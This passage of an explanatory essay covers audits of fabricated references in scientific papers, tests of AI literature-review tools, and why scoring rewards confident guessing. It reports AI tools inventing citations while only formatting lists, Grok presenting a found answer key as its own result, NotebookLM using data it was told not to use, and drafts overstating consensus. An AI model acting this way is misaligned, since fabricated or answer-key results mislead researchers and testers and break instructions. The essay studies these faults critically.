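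Some genuine references always remain unmatched, so Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022. They treated the rise above that level as the share of hallucinated references:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT.

The table gives their estimates for August 2025. The first three collections hold preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for a journal's review.

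| Collection | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues checked a 10% sample of papers.

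The weakness of this method is that it would also count as hallucination any other change that made references harder to match after 2022, such as a shift towards citing very recent or unindexed work. However, Zhao and colleagues have evidence linking the rise to language models. On arXiv, subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.441), and the same held for individual papers. The increase also came mostly from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. This pattern would be expected if many authors accepted a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them. Authors with few earlier publications were more likely to do so, perhaps because they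 know the literature less well.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Slow journal publication cannot explain this delay, because it also occurred on preprint servers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the arrival of AI search and research assistants may have caused the rise by making it easy to generate citations in bulk. If so, retrieval could have lowered the share of references that models invent while increasing the number of invented references that end up in papers.

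Existing checks stopped few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, they found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version.

The other audit began after a journal editor queried a reference in a commentary by Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University. Topaz had checked all the references, but the chatbot used to polish the commentary had inserted a fabricated one, as Topaz told the journalist Lin Zichen (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?"). Topaz and colleagues then examined 2,471,758 papers that appeared in PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. They published the results in *The Lancet* as a letter, *Fabricated citations*.

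Their method relies on the PubMed identifier, a number assigned to each article in the PubMed database. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of 125.6 million references had one, and that the researchers excluded the other 23%. They compared the printed details of each included reference with the PubMed record for its identifier. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team used AI to screen out mismatches with harmless causes, such as an informally shortened title. They then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They recorded an identifier error if the work appeared in any of these and a fabrication if it appeared in none. Human reviewers checked the results, and precision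 was 91%.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had only one or two. In one extreme case, a 2025 article on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. The fake references fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

The rates are easy to misread because some count papers with at least one fabricated reference and others count the fabricated references themselves. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers affected therefore rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and about tenfold by early 2026. The widely quoted twelvefold rise, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, is a rise in fabricated references. CIDRAP's rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for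 early 2026 must also count references, because one paper in 277 equals only 36 per 10,000.

Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. These rates must count affected papers rather than references. The overall rate has to lie between the two, and 2,810 affected papers out of 2,471,758 gives 11.4 per 10,000. Counting references would give 16.4, which is possible only if almost every paper was a review. Reviews tend to cite more works, so part of the gap may reflect their having more references that could be wrong.

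Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but the rates they report differ widely. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 1 reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about 1 in 370, some 20 times as high. Much of the difference probably arises because a paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch a fabrication only if it carried a false one. They also did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that their system finds, as noted in Practical Neurology. Their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers far more references but could include real ones that are merely hard to find.

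Neither audit can show how a particular reference came about. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source. They found 11 papers in one surgical journal by the same two core authors, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

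Researchers who study language models have also published hallucinated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025.

### The commentary that PNAS retracted

On 29 September 2025, *PNAS* published "Curiouser and curiouser: Meningeal lymphoid structures in the aging brain", a commentary by two researchers at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University in Israel. It retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026. According to the retraction notice, as described by Li and Mei (2026) in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), the editors had noticed citations they could not verify. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references did not appear in any public database.

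The authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the output before submitting. They had also used generative AI to make a figure, which broke a separate journal rule.

A chatbot can introduce false references even when it is only asked to format a list of sources the author has already chosen. A PubMed identifier is a serial number that contains no information about the article. Ordinary reference software sends the number to PubMed and copies the record. A language model that does not look up the number has to predict the reference, and it will produce one that suits the surrounding text. If the identifiers were correct, the authors probably started with real papers and lost them when the chatbot formatted the list. Comparing each identifier with its PubMed record, as Topaz and colleagues did, would have exposed the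 problem in minutes.

### What automatic checkers can catch

People rarely make that comparison. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly. Open tools such as CiteAudit, described in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, can now do the routine part of the checking.

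A checker should search for the cited work rather than rely on a model's memory. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models and other tools detect hallucinated citations. When the citations were to papers newer than their training data, many models flagged nearly all of them as hallucinated, because the real papers were as absent from that data as the invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data, did not show this rise in false alarms on the same papers.

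Searching also has a weakness, because fabricated references are entering the databases. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries with no real publication behind them. Their own audit accepted a title as valid if several papers had cited it, so a fabrication that enough authors copied would have passed. They also worry that future models will learn fabricated references from published papers. There is little sign of this so far. In the test of 26 models, those that fabricated a reference generally made up a new one and rarely reused parts of fabrications already in the literature.

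All of these tools check whether a work exists and whether its details are right. A correct reference to the blood-pressure trial would pass them all even if it were cited for the claim that the drug prevents strokes.

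## Reviews of many papers: where a field's distinctions are lost

A literature review describes what a body of research has found, where studies disagree and what nobody knows yet. Even if it cites only real papers and summarises each one correctly, it can leave out the most important work or list studies without comparing them. A system that writes a review has to search for papers, get their text, judge which ones matter, compare them and write up the result. Later steps rarely recover information lost in earlier ones. If the search misses a trial in which a drug failed in people with kidney disease, the review will not mention that exception, however careful the writing.

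The most detailed test of these stages used research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern in which warm, dry air spreads over moist air nearer the ground. This can lead to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In 2025 the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues published a review of 102 journal articles that contained the phrase "Spanish plume". They had classified 18 by hand as discussing the plume substantially and 84 as mentioning it only in passing. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used this collection as an answer key for six AI tools. They ran each tool once per task in July and August 2026, so some differences between the tools may be due to chance. Developers have since released newer models.

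### What the search never reaches

Five of the tools had to find as many articles containing the phrase as possible. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the 102, ChatGPT's deep research mode 40, Gemini's 16, Claude Code 15 and the research mode on Claude's website 7. Together they found 57. Gemini may have found more than 16, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16.

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, programs that run on the user's computer and can use its browser. Al Kalbani and colleagues reran both with the same prompt after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. Codex then found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. So lack of access had caused most of the failures that looked like poor searching.

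Paywalls were only part of the problem. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before signing in. Codex was not blocked and found 8. The database Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. The magazine *Weather*, which published 35 of the 102 articles, offers most of its older issues online only as scanned images that a text search cannot read. Signing in got the agents past both the paywalls and some of the blocks on automated requests, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

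The tools missed older articles more often than recent ones. Without controlled access, the five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Even after the login, Claude Code found 93% of the recent articles and 39% of those from before 2000. A review built on such a search would make a field look younger than it is, and might credit an idea to the most recent author to restate it.

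A system may also lack access to the full text of the papers it reviews. In an analysis of errors in its own generated surveys, *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports that the system often had only a title and an abstract for inaccessible papers, which made it difficult to compare studies in detail. Abstracts can also overstate a paper's findings, so a review based on them may be overconfident as well as lacking in detail.

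Agents also miss papers in fields where most work is free to read, so lack of access cannot explain every omission. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research and measured recall, the share of the papers cited by the human experts that an agent found. OpenAI's o3 did best of the seven with 20.92%, or about 11 of the 53 papers in an average survey. Three later agents reached at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers. These figures probably understate how useful the searches were, since two experts writing about the same topic would not cite the same papers either.

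Narrower questions give better results. Librarians at Singapore Management University ran the search tool Undermind on the topics of published systematic reviews, which try to include every study that meets fixed criteria. *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, reports that Undermind found about 30% to 80% of the included studies in around eight minutes. The company behind Elicit, a rival tool, reported 85% recall in February 2026. Recall of 85% is enough for an overview, but a systematic review that misses 15% of the trials could reach the wrong conclusion about a drug.

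### Choosing what to search for

Al Kalbani and colleagues gave the tools the exact phrase to look for, but Tay argues that a more stubborn problem comes earlier, in deciding what counts as part of the topic. Subfields often study the same thing under different names. One group may write about "renal impairment" and another about "reduced filtration rate", and a researcher who knows only the first term will not think to search for the second. The title of the 2025 review also uses the term "elevated mixed layer" for the plume. An article that used only this term would not have been among the 102, so the test could not penalise a tool for missing it.

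Tay's evidence comes from about 18 months of asking dissatisfied Undermind users for their failed queries. Most were broad questions that crossed disciplines and required the tool to connect subfields with no shared vocabulary. Tay also quotes Neal Haddaway, a specialist in evidence synthesis, who found that AI misses small subfields when asked simply what research exists. Complaints alone cannot show how often such searches succeed, and at least one of Tay's examples failed partly because the tool's index contained few books.

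Different names for the same thing are also less of an obstacle than they used to be. Many newer tools convert a question and a passage into lists of numbers and compare these, so they can match "renal impairment" with "kidney disease". This does not help much if nobody has yet written about the connection a researcher has in mind, and it does not show whether a paper on a neighbouring subject belongs in the review.

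A model that selects its own papers seems to favour work that is already prominent. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares two reviews written by the same model, one based on papers the model selected and the other on papers the researchers selected. The researchers described the first as "mainstream, technocratic, politically neutral". This was a qualitative judgement on a single topic, and the researchers were comparing the model's selection with their own. But Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, found a similar pattern in early reports by OpenAI's and Google's agents on language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages. The reports contained little misinformation, but they missed valuable work and relied mostly on existing surveys instead of the original papers. An ordinary Google search turned up more recent work and covered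 more of the field.

These comparisons support a limited version of Tay's argument. An expert may not need to do the search, but the results improve when an expert supplies the key papers or the terms that other subfields use.

### Mentioning a topic and studying it

Once a system has the papers, it has to assess how much each one matters. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the full text of all 102 articles and had them build a table with one row per article. The columns included the plume's role in the article and a supporting quotation.

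The tools were good at copying. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the article, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. They were much worse at judging what an article did with the term. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially, but they also put many passing mentions in that group: 40% of them for Claude Code, 77% for NotebookLM and 79% for Codex. Codex therefore labelled 18 + 66 = 84 articles as substantial, and was right about only

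18 / 84 ≈ 21%

of them. A reader of its table would conclude that the plume had a large research literature, when most of those articles only name it on the way to something else.

The same mistake could happen in medicine. A paper on kidney disease might mention in its introduction that a drug lowered blood pressure in an earlier trial. If a system counts that paper as a study of the drug, it counts one trial as two.

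The 2025 review recorded a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front, in seven of the articles. NotebookLM identified six of these but also reported troughs in 33 others. The 2025 review had set out to document an ambiguity in the term "Spanish plume", which can mean either the stream of dry air or the whole weather pattern. The three tools agreed with the human classification of how the term was used for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the articles. Some of the disagreements may be defensible, since the scoring treated the human table as correct throughout.

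Models can also reject relevant papers. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), a pair of models screened abstracts for a review in which people had selected 71 papers for final inclusion. The models wrongly rejected 30 of the 55 papers behind a paywall but only 2 of the 16 that were free to read. The researchers had expected such a gap because models probably see more open-access papers in training. However, the numbers are small, and the paywalled papers may have differed in other ways, such as age.

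### Sorting studies and merging them

A reviewer then has to work out how the studies relate. Experts surveying a field often draw a tree of categories, with broad approaches at the top and finer distinctions below. To test this skill separately from searching, Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact papers that the experts had cited. The experts' trees had 4.86 levels on average, and the deepest of 70 model runs fell 0.89 levels short. A model that skips a level may put two methods side by side even though one is a special case of the other. When the researchers pushed models to build deeper trees, the models split the papers into fragments that matched the experts' categories less well.

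The models were better at grouping papers that belonged together. On ten surveys, their groups matched the published ones more closely (35.76% on a scale that corrects for chance) than two human annotators' groups matched each other (22.92%). The annotators did better on the hierarchy. On all ten surveys, with the trees adjusted to the same depth, their paths from broad topic to paper were closer to the experts' than the models' paths were. Most of the remaining gap came from category names rather than misplaced papers.

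*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a confident synthesis can combine several papers into a claim that none of them makes. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in older adults, and another study finds that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. A generated review might cite both for the statement that the drug prevents strokes in older adults. Both studies are real and relevant, but neither measured whether the drug prevents strokes. A careful human reviewer might draw the same connection but would call it an inference.

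The opposite fault is leaving the papers unconnected. In the error analysis of *SurveyAgent-HKA*, the most common problem in the generated surveys was too little discussion and insight (16 cases), ahead of missing topics (13) and missing key references (12). The system reads each paper separately and passes condensed notes to the writing stage. If the notes omit that one trial excluded people with kidney disease and another did not, the writing stage cannot explain why the trials' results differ.

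### Accurate text and exaggerated agreement

In the final test with the plume articles, the same three tools each wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as how the meaning of the term had changed and where the air comes from. The drafts ran from about 3,600 to 7,500 words. Schultz, the lead author of the 2025 review, and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a severe-storm researcher who had not worked on that review, rated the drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one.

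Both experts rated every draft higher for accuracy than for insight. Anderson-Frey gave the three drafts 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight, and wrote that one of Codex's answers "circles around a whole lot of nothing". Schultz was more generous and gave Claude Code's draft 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight. The study's overall verdict of little insight therefore fits Anderson-Frey's scores much better than Schultz's. The two gave identical scores only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently.

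They agreed that the drafts exaggerated how far researchers agree. NotebookLM's draft included the phrase "absolute consensus", although the prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Schultz noticed that all three drafts used unusually strong language when discussing areas of agreement. Presumably, asking a model for areas of agreement leads it to produce some, just as asking for references can lead it to invent them.

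The experts also found errors that only a specialist would be likely to notice:

- One draft described the plume as a warm, moist layer. In the original definition from 1968, it is warm, dry air above a moist layer.
- One abbreviated "capping inversion", the lid of warm air that holds storms back, as CIN. Meteorologists use CIN for convective inhibition, a different quantity.
- One had a warm conveyor belt, a current of rising warm air, bringing in cooler air.
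- Two changed the name of "underrunning", in which moist air flows out from beneath the lid and can then form storms. They called it "undercutting" or "edge-of-lid escape", terms that a reader could not look up.
- None recognised that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa, which is central to the debate over where the plume originates.

The first of these errors came from the literature, because several of the 102 articles describe the plume as moist. A fact-checker who compared the sentence with those articles would have approved it. A reviewer would catch the error only by knowing that the later articles misused the term, which counting sources will not reveal. NotebookLM also attributed a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript to a 2024 article.

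The prompt may partly explain the lack of insight. It required a source and page for every claim and ruled out outside knowledge, but didn't call for interpretation, so the safest way to follow it was to report what each article said. The tools did better when they had to suggest future research. Codex and Claude Code both proposed tracing the origin of the air across many events and deciding on a clear definition, and Codex also proposed studying plumes that produced no storms. The 2025 review had made similar recommendations, and the models could have seen it in training, though the researchers found no sign of this.

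### Two tests of medical reviews

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (*Scientific Reports*), Sollini, Pini and colleagues had six models redo their own group's systematic review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. They deliberately used simple prompts, because most medical teams have no training in writing better ones, and repeated the test in February and April 2025.

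The human reviewers had selected 18 articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 of them in the second round, ChatGPT 9 and xAI's Grok 8. Claude could not search PubMed at the time and said so. The models then received all 18 articles and had to fill in 11 details about each, such as patient characteristics and treatment results. DeepSeek R1 got 93% of the details right, but only 7 of the 18 articles were free of errors. This is close to what one should expect if errors are independent, since the chance of getting all 11 details right is then 0.93¹¹, or about 45%, which corresponds to about 8 articles.

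For the last task, the researchers supplied the human team's tables and figures along with the articles, so the models only had to write the paper. No model produced a satisfactory draft. DeepSeek's main text ran to 487 words, compared with 4,252 in the human paper, and only Claude included a reference list. The drafts often lacked standard parts of a systematic review, but they read well enough to mislead a non-expert. The scoring measured agreement with the published paper, which some of the raters had written, so a good draft that took another approach would have lost marks. Stronger prompts might also have fixed the more basic faults, such as missing references.

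A tool with web access can undermine such tests by finding the answer key. Grok found the human team's paper online and presented the paper's table as the result. NotebookLM used the public data behind the 2025 plume review despite an instruction not to, so Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard its search.

*Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2025), a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes a less formal test. The researchers asked four early deep research tools for a review of oculomics, the study of what the eye can reveal about health elsewhere in the body. Gemini's review was well organised but shallow. The review by the agent Manus drew, by its own account, on nearly 300 papers, but gave most of them only a short, superficial sentence each. OpenAI's o1-pro did best, and the researchers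 passed its reviews to experts and non-experts.

The non-experts struggled to tell the text from a conventional review article, and one praised how smoothly it explained a complex topic. The experts also found it readable and broadly sound, but they noticed descriptions of prospective trials that never took place and a false statement that no AI device for oculomics had regulatory approval. The reviews also cited some articles that did not exist. Many claims towards the end of the longer texts had no reference. In places the tool paraphrased earlier reviews without going back to the original studies.

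The experts disagreed about how much the lack of depth mattered. One called the text "essentially just paraphrasing previous articles". Another also wanted more critical appraisal, but added that most published narrative reviews lack it too and are "not as good as this". A third thought that a mid-tier journal would probably accept the text. The commentary reports remarks like these but no scores, so readers cannot tell which view was typical. The remarks do suggest that an AI-generated review can be shallow by an expert's standard and still be as good as many published reviews.

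### How OpenScholar searches, drafts and revises

More favourable evidence comes from OpenScholar, a system that answers research questions with short, cited syntheses. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions developed it. Asai, He and colleagues described the system in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

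The system stores 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of about 250 words. A retriever compares the question with these passages by meaning and selects the 100 closest. The system adds papers from a keyword search and a web search. A second program, the reranker, then reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. It keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives some weight to the paper's citation count. For a question that spans several papers, the ten best passages go to a language model.

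Let x be the question, P the passages and G the language model. The model writes a first draft y₀ and then up to three sentences of feedback on it, f₁ to f₃. One of these might point out that the draft reports results for only one type of task and should cover others. If the feedback identifies missing content, the system searches again and adds what it finds to P. The model then revises the draft once for each piece of feedback:

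yₖ = G(x, P, yₖ₋₁, fₖ).

Finally, it checks whether the passages support the claims that need a citation and inserts missing references. This loop addresses omissions because the model can retrieve material that the first search did not return, but only if it detects that the material is missing.

The researchers removed individual parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. With GPT-4o as the language model, the correctness score on computer science questions fell from 57.7 to 55.1 without the feedback and to 52.4 without the reranker. With a much smaller model they had trained themselves, removing the feedback made almost no difference. Revision could also make an answer worse. When the team used the same process to generate training data, a model that compared the versions preferred the first draft about 20% of the time. The published version of the system beat GPT-4o by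 6.1% and the literature tool PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

In the human trial, 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their own fields. Sixteen such experts, including those 12, then compared answers in pairs, though nobody rated answers to their own questions. According to the published results, as given by the University of Washington, the experts preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers to the human ones 51% of the time, and those of OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time. GPT-4o on its own won 32% of its comparisons. GPT-4o wrote the answers both with and without OpenScholar, so the difference must come from OpenScholar's search and revisions. With ties counted separately, the human answers won 37% of the comparisons with the small model and 23% of those with the larger one.

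*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of literature matters. Twelve physicists wrote 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than other superconductors. They graded six systems from 2024 without knowing which was which. The two systems that worked from 1,726 selected experimental papers did better than the four that relied on training and web search, particularly on comprehensiveness and evidence.

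### Why short answers can win while long reviews disappoint

The favourable and unfavourable results come from very different comparisons, as the table shows.

| Test | What the systems wrote | Human text for comparison | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | An answer to one question | Answers that took 56 minutes on average | Coverage, organisation, relevance, usefulness |
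| Al Kalbani and colleagues | A synthesis of 102 articles | None in the blind rating | Writing, depth, accuracy, insight, usefulness |
| Sollini and colleagues | A full systematic review | A published paper that took about 84 hours | Agreement with that paper |
| Ong and colleagues | A full review article | None | Accuracy, structure, depth of synthesis |

The studies differ most in the human work they use as a standard. In Asai and colleagues' study, a postdoc had 56 minutes to find the papers, read them and write an answer, which gives a large advantage to a system that can search 45 million papers in moments. The human team in the prostate cancer study spent about 50 hours on searching and selection alone. Asai and colleagues' experts might have written much better answers with a week for each.

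Reviewing a whole field is also harder than answering one question. A good answer can draw on only about ten passages, but a review has to decide which papers are central, keep definitions consistent over thousands of words and explain disagreements between studies that may never mention each other. A longer text gives the system more chances to make mistakes, as Schultz remarked about Claude Code's draft.

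The length of OpenScholar's answers does not explain how well they did against the human ones, although they were 2.0 to 2.4 times as long. When the researchers had GPT-4o shorten a sample of 50 to about 330 words, roughly the human length, experts preferred the shortened answers or called it a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for the full versions. However, the shortened answers scored slightly higher for coverage than the full ones (4.6 against 4.38), even though cutting text cannot add coverage. The sampled questions may have been easier, or the raters may have been responding partly to how clearly an answer presented its points.

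The raters spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to read the cited papers. Asai and colleagues measured citation accuracy separately and acknowledge that the raters may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to factual correctness. When raters explained their choices, they mentioned coverage most often, in 29% of a sample of 59 explanations. Some complained that the systems cited outdated or unrepresentative papers. Tay concludes that the trial rewarded breadth and organisation, which are the strengths of a descriptive review, and did not test whether a system can identify what a field has overlooked.

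Short answers can also disappoint raters who have a list of what the answers should include. For a question about the evidence for one theory of superconductivity, Guo and colleagues' panel listed ten items that a comprehensive answer should include, but even the best responses covered only a few. The prompt called for a concise answer, which excuses some of the omissions, but a rater without the list might not have noticed them.

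Some evidence also favours full-length generated surveys. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a system that takes structured notes on each paper, groups related papers, compares them and follows their citations to find more. Experts preferred its surveys to human-written ones in 83.3% of judgements on overall quality and in all judgements on depth. Since 83.3% is five out of six, there may have been few comparisons. Still, the system explicitly compares papers, which other generated surveys failed to do. This suggests that some of the shallowness in those surveys comes from how developers built the systems that produced them.

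The unfavourable tests do not show how a typical human review would have scored. Al Kalbani and colleagues did not include a human-written synthesis with the three generated ones. Anderson-Frey gave the drafts averages of 2.8 to 2.9 out of 5, but nobody knows how she would have scored an ordinary published review under the same conditions.

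## Why training favours confident guesses and general statements

An AI-written review can describe a trial that never took place, and it can also make statements too general to be wrong. Both faults may come partly from the way developers score their models. A test with an answer key gives credit only for the exact answer, so a model scores better by guessing than by admitting it does not know. A rater or preference model compares two pieces of prose without an answer key, and may favour the one that sounds more thorough.

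### Errors from the first stage of training

Some errors arise before anyone has scored a model's answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed mathematically that a model trained on text without a single mistake should still be expected to produce falsehoods. Their argument compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

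error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

A model learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout the training text, so it rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one was missing from the text, the model cannot recognise the right date and will probably write a wrong one. The share of facts that appear exactly once indicates how many are missing, because a text with many one-off facts has probably left out many others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

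References to papers fit this account less well. Most publications appear in several places, such as a journal's website, the author's CV and other papers, so few should be one-off facts, yet models have invented references at high rates. In the version that *Nature* published, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores exact titles less well than a database does.

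The result also applies only to the first stage of training. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Developers measure the results of later training with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Suppose that one question asks in which year a little-known trial began, and that the model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, the expected score for guessing is

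p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being correct scores p on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. On 100 such questions with p = 0.2, a model that always guesses will score about 20 and give about 80 false answers, while a model that always answers "I don't know" will score 0.

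The result changes if each wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for guessing is then p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the guess about the trial has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its threshold as students do in exams with negative marking.

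Few benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

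To see how this affects the choice of methods, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the share of questions that four models got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, and rounding could shift them by about a percentage point.

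| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. Most people looking up a fact would accept that trade, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the drop in right answers. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the check had negative total scores, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

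This experiment shows which methods a leaderboard would favour, but not that leaderboards caused the models to guess, because nobody trained one model with penalties and another without them. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess. Of two OpenAI models given the same questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate but got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.8 also declined about half of the requests for biomedical references.

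The same reasoning that applies to quizzes applies to the details in a review. Marking answers as right or wrong gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or replacing it with something vaguer but true. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a bluffing student writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct general statement and an incorrect specific one. Smaller models tended to favour the correct general statement, but larger ones favoured the incorrect specific one. If large models do the same when writing reviews, one that is unsure of a trial's sample size would be more likely to give a wrong number than to write "several hundred".

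Human ratings may add to the pressure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

### How researchers built vague and specific answers

None of this explains why a model would write a vague sentence such as "The drug shows promise for cardiovascular health" rather than make a specific guess. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) provides the best evidence of a pressure towards such writing. It tested whether preference models favour five features of machine-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

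One example is a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The specific answer gives a single causal chain, in which exercise reduces the fat around the internal organs and this lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, and then begins to explain how. The vague answer lists benefits for weight, body composition, health and well-being. The first two overlap and the last two would be true of almost any healthy habit, so this answer covers less than it seems to. A researcher could test the specific answer by measuring fat and inflammation, but it is hard to think of a result that would refute the vague one.

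To test vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 research questions about language technology. People had written 78 of them for a dataset called KIWI, and the researchers generated the other 22. They chose research questions because these need precise answers, so a preference for vagueness would be a clear fault.

GPT-4o first answered each question normally. It then rewrote the answer to touch on many aspects of the subject without much detail on any of them. Finally, it made this vague version concrete again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect, keeping the length about the same. The researchers compared only the two rewritten versions because rewriting can also introduce unrequested changes, such as smoother grammar. Comparing against the original would have mixed the effects of those changes with the effect of vagueness.

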